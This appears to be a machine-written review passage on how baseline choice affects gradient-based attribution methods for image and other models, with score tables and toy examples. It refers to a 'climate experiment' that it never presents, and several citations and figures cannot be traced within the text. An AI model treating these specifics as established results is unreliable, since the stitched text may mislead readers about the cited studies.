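A method that multiplies inner features by their gradients implicitly compares them with inner values of zero, which no image may produce. Cui and Fan make the comparison explicit, which helps against such hidden baselines but doesn't make the attributions less dependent on the baseline. Swapping baseline images changes the total by the same amount as before.

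Cui and Fan also want to judge explanations by the "attribution error" (the completeness residual) rather than by removing features. A rule that gives the whole total to feature 1 has an attribution error of zero, so this test cannot replace the others. In their own experiments, the errors were small at every layer they tried, while the maps looked very different from layer to layer. They conclude that all layers explain the model equally well, but a safer conclusion is that the error does not measure what differs between the maps.

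### Scores with different baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* runs its three-baseline comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. The score, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
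| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |
| Range | 0.147 | 0.078 | 0.032 |

The ranges are unlikely to be noise, because the three methods scored within about 0.003 of the first row's values in the paper's main test, which used the same network and the all-zero baseline.

However, most of the difference between the methods comes from that row. Between the other two baselines, Integrated Gradients varies by 0.032, which is less than the guided method's 0.044 and equal to the spectral method's range over all three. Users of Integrated Gradients can therefore get much of the benefit of the spectral path by avoiding the all-zero image. Each method also has a different best baseline, and the guided method beats the spectral one with the average colour.

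The spectral path is sensitive to a setting of its own, the overlap ω. On photographs of pets, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363. That drop is larger than the range of scores for Integrated Gradients in the table, although the datasets differ. Values of ω from 0.3 to 0.5 generally gave similar scores. The spectral path's advantage also may not carry over to other kinds of data. In a small study on text, it approached the performance of Integrated Gradients only when the overlap was large.

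Myana and colleagues tested their method with twelve baselines on two networks, ResNet101 and the transformer EVA-02. Five baselines were constant: all zeros, all ones, a random colour, and the mean and median of each colour channel. The other seven were two kinds of noise, a blurred copy, and four scrambled versions of the photograph. In the table, object overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches the object's true outline, and 1 is a perfect match.

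| Network | Score | Five constant baselines | All twelve baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Insertion | 0.587–0.591 | 0.549–0.618 |
| EVA-02 | Deletion | 0.537–0.538 | 0.537–0.659 |
| EVA-02 | Object overlap | 0.121–0.132 | 0.027–0.132 |
| ResNet101 | Insertion | 0.482–0.492 | 0.425–0.492 |
| ResNet101 | Deletion | 0.325–0.328 | 0.325–0.376 |
| ResNet101 | Object overlap | 0.156–0.162 | 0.137–0.166 |

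These scores were similar across constant colours, but the effect of other baselines depended on the network. Compared with the all-zero baseline, uniform noise reduced object overlap by 31% on EVA-02, but it gave the best overlap on ResNet101. Gaussian noise reduced overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly at all on ResNet101. A random colour made attributions on ResNet101 about a hundred times more sensitive to small input changes, but had no such effect on EVA-02.

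These figures do not show that the new method depends less on the baseline than Integrated Gradients does, because only the new method was tested with all twelve baselines. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons between methods still hold because every method that needs a chosen baseline used the same black image. The comparisons hold for that image, but the ranking could change with another baseline. The DiffID score of Integrated Gradients nearly doubled when the baseline changed from all zeros to a blurred copy of the input.

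Haug and colleagues found in 2021 that none of the six kinds of baseline they tested was best on all five of their tabular datasets.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained a network that detects depression from the brain recordings of 140 adults, half of them patients. Gradient-based methods and methods that alter parts of the signal agreed substantially on which electrodes mattered, while Deep SHAP gave a distinct pattern. As the climate experiment showed, such a disagreement can come from the reference data as well as the algorithm, unless the methods share a baseline.

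Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute attributions over time before comparing electrodes. These averages stay the same when a change of baseline only reverses signs, because an attribution that goes from +60 to −60 counts as 60 both times.

### Steady scores and steady splits

Ranking methods by their DiffID ranges can give a different order from ranking them by how much their attributions vary. For example, for the product x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the total attribution is 6 with either (1, 0) or (0, 1) as the baseline. The last column gives how much credit moves between the features when the baseline changes.

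| Method | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Credit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, 4.5) | (4, 2) | 2.5 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients, features in one row | (1.5, 4.5) | (4, 2) | 2.5 |
| Entropy-regularized, τ = 3 | (3.5, 2.5) | (4.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| Entropy-regularized, very large τ | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |

The guided method varied about half as much as Integrated Gradients on DiffID, but here it shifts more than twice as much credit. The first row assumes that only the feature with the smaller gradient moves at any moment. From (1, 0), the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ moves first and changes nothing. Then x₂ moves and gets all 6. From (0, 1), x₂ moves first and x₁ gets all 6. A path that adapts to the gradients can make the split more dependent on the baseline, because changing the baseline can change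 the order in which the features move.

The bottom row is the steadiest, although it contains no information about the model beyond the total.

Two sets of attributions can also get the same score while ranking the features in opposite orders. Take f = x₁ + x₂ with the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (0.1, 0.9) from the baseline (0.9, 0.1), and (0.9, 0.1) from the baseline (0.1, 0.9). If the test replaces removed features with zero, the output falls from 2 to 1 to 0 whichever feature is removed first, so both sets of attributions have the same DiffID. Something similar can happen in photographs because many neighbouring pixels carry the same evidence, so two maps that highlight different parts of a dog may score equally well.

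DiffID also depends on the replacement value, so the three ranges reflect the effects of both the test and the methods. Measuring baseline dependence alone requires comparing attribution maps from baselines that give the same model output.

The results above for the spectral, entropy-regularized and FRInGe methods come from the groups that developed them, who also chose the networks, settings and scores. Two of these groups got opposite results for Guided Integrated Gradients, an older method that neither developed. It had better deletion scores than Integrated Gradients on all three ImageNet networks in the spectral paper, but worse ones on all six networks in the tests by Myana and colleagues. Both groups used black baselines and 200 steps, but they used different networks and procedures for removing pixels. If such choices can reverse the order of two established methods, they could also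 account for part of a new method's advantage.

### The methods compared

The last column of the table mixes different measures, so only the three DiffID ranges can be compared with each other. For input invariance, "shifts" means adding a fixed amount to each feature, and "units" means rescaling features separately. Methods that use a baseline or a reference distribution pass only if the user applies the same change to the baseline or distribution.

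| Method | Baseline needed | Complete | Input invariance | Measured variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | No | Shifts | No baseline to change |
| Gradient × input | Zero, implicit | Only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Units | No baseline to change |
| Integrated Gradients | One | Yes | Shifts and units | DiffID range 0.147 over three baselines |
| Integrated Gradients on inner features | One image | Yes, at any layer | Shifts and units | Total changes as for Integrated Gradients |
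| Guided Integrated Gradients | One | Yes | Shifts | DiffID range 0.078 over three baselines |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | One | Yes | Shifts | DiffID range 0.032 over three baselines |
| Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients | One | Yes, but unused features get credit | Shifts | Object overlap 0.027–0.132 on EVA-02 and 0.137–0.166 on ResNet101 over twelve baselines |
| SHAP with marginal replacement | A reference distribution | Yes, relative to the average output | Shifts and units | Top feature differed in 43% of pairs of 100-row samples on one credit dataset |
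| FRInGe | None chosen, computed from a reference prediction | Relative to the image it reaches | Constant shifts | No baseline to change, but the settings affect the result |
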